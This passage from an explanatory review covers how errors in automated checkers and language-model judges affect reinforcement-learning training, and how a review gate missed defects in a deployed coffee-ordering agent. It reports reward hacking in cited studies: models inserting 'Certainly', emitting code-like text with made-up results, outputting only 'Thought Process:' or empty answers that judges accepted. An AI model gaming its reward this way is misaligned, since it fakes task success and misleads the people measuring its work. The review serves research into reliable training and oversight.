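At a J of 0.3, the model gained 3.2 points when all the mistakes were false rejections and 1.8 points when they were all false acceptances. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory of late training, but the theory predicts the opposite, that errors disappear faster when there are no false rejections.

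Their equation for the speed of learning at any stage fits the result better. The training method divides rewards by their standard deviation, which gives a reward more weight when most answers don't get one. For a model that is right 12.8% of the time, the equation predicts that learning is initially about 2.3 times as fast with only false rejections as with only false acceptances. The speeds are equal when the model is right half the time, and beyond that point false rejections slow learning more. So which kind of random mistake does more harm may depend on how accurate the model already is.

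Real judges' mistakes aren't random, and a model can learn to exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums of decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific faults into the checker:

| Fault in the checker | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B after training | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
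| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

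With random faults, false acceptances harmed Qwen more, while false rejections harmed OLMo more. With systematic faults, the false acceptances in the table were far worse for both models. Models rewarded for the word "Certainly" put it at the start of their answers and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but had little incentive to improve. Models rewarded for "python" learned to write code-like text followed by a made-up result.

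False rejections did much less damage, even in an extreme case. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, it initially rejected almost all right answers, but Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and kept improving. A model can adapt to false rejections and still do the task, but if the checker accepts wrong answers, the model may not need to do the task.

The overall rate of false acceptances poorly predicted how much they harmed training. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer. At first it accepted fewer wrong answers than a checker that accepted near misses on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Using a perfect checker on every tenth training step largely repaired the "Certainly" run, but the "python" run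 needed one on every second step.

These faults are artificial, but language models used as judges have caused similar failures. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a judge that tended to accept answers with a generic opening, and after training, over 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

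Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on Python problems, with rewards from either the real tests or a language model judge that predicted whether each program would pass them. The average score on the real tests was 0.487 before training. It peaked at 0.900 with rewards from the real tests, 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion. In the run with the smaller judge, the score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising.

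Both judges accepted more than 90% of right answers, but a larger share of the answers the smaller judge accepted were wrong. This fits the idea that false acceptances were what harmed training, though there was only one run per judge, and by the end the two judges were grading answers from different models. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates artificially, but that experiment can't show which kind of error is worse. They flipped the verdicts on all the right answers in a group, or on all the wrong ones. Either flip gives every answer in the group the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that group.

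False rejections also do harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, correcting a rule-based maths checker's false rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. Some false acceptances are harmless, however. Incomplete unit tests inflated one model's training reward by 8.4 points without affecting its accuracy on new problems, because the model never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model.

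### Checking a deployed agent

Missed errors can also reach customers. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A language model reviews each conversation, and a separate gate decides whether it passes. For the study, a test program simulated customers, who sent five to nine messages per conversation, and people read the transcripts to find the real defects.

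In one batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects. The "one in five" in the title is a rough running estimate of 18% across batches.

The judge model did notice these defects. In 125 of a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. Its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it marked 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use the form, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The miss rate therefore measures the whole system and is weak evidence of how accurate the judge model is.

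Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate, but that could also block many sound conversations. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations from the test program, and at least one of them found a defect in 16 (20%). The judge wrote bug notes in 57% of its set. If the two sets are comparable, most of the judge's notes were false alarms, unless the human reviewers missed many defects.

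No correction can recover the true defect rate from a gate that passes everything, because its R is 100% and its W is 0%, which makes R + W − 1 zero. When a gate that catches a fifth of defects reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate is 50% if it raises no false alarms and 33% if it flags 5% of sound conversations. Zhang and colleagues present such figures only as an illustration, because they didn't measure the gate's false alarms and their simulated customers create more difficult situations than ordinary customers would.
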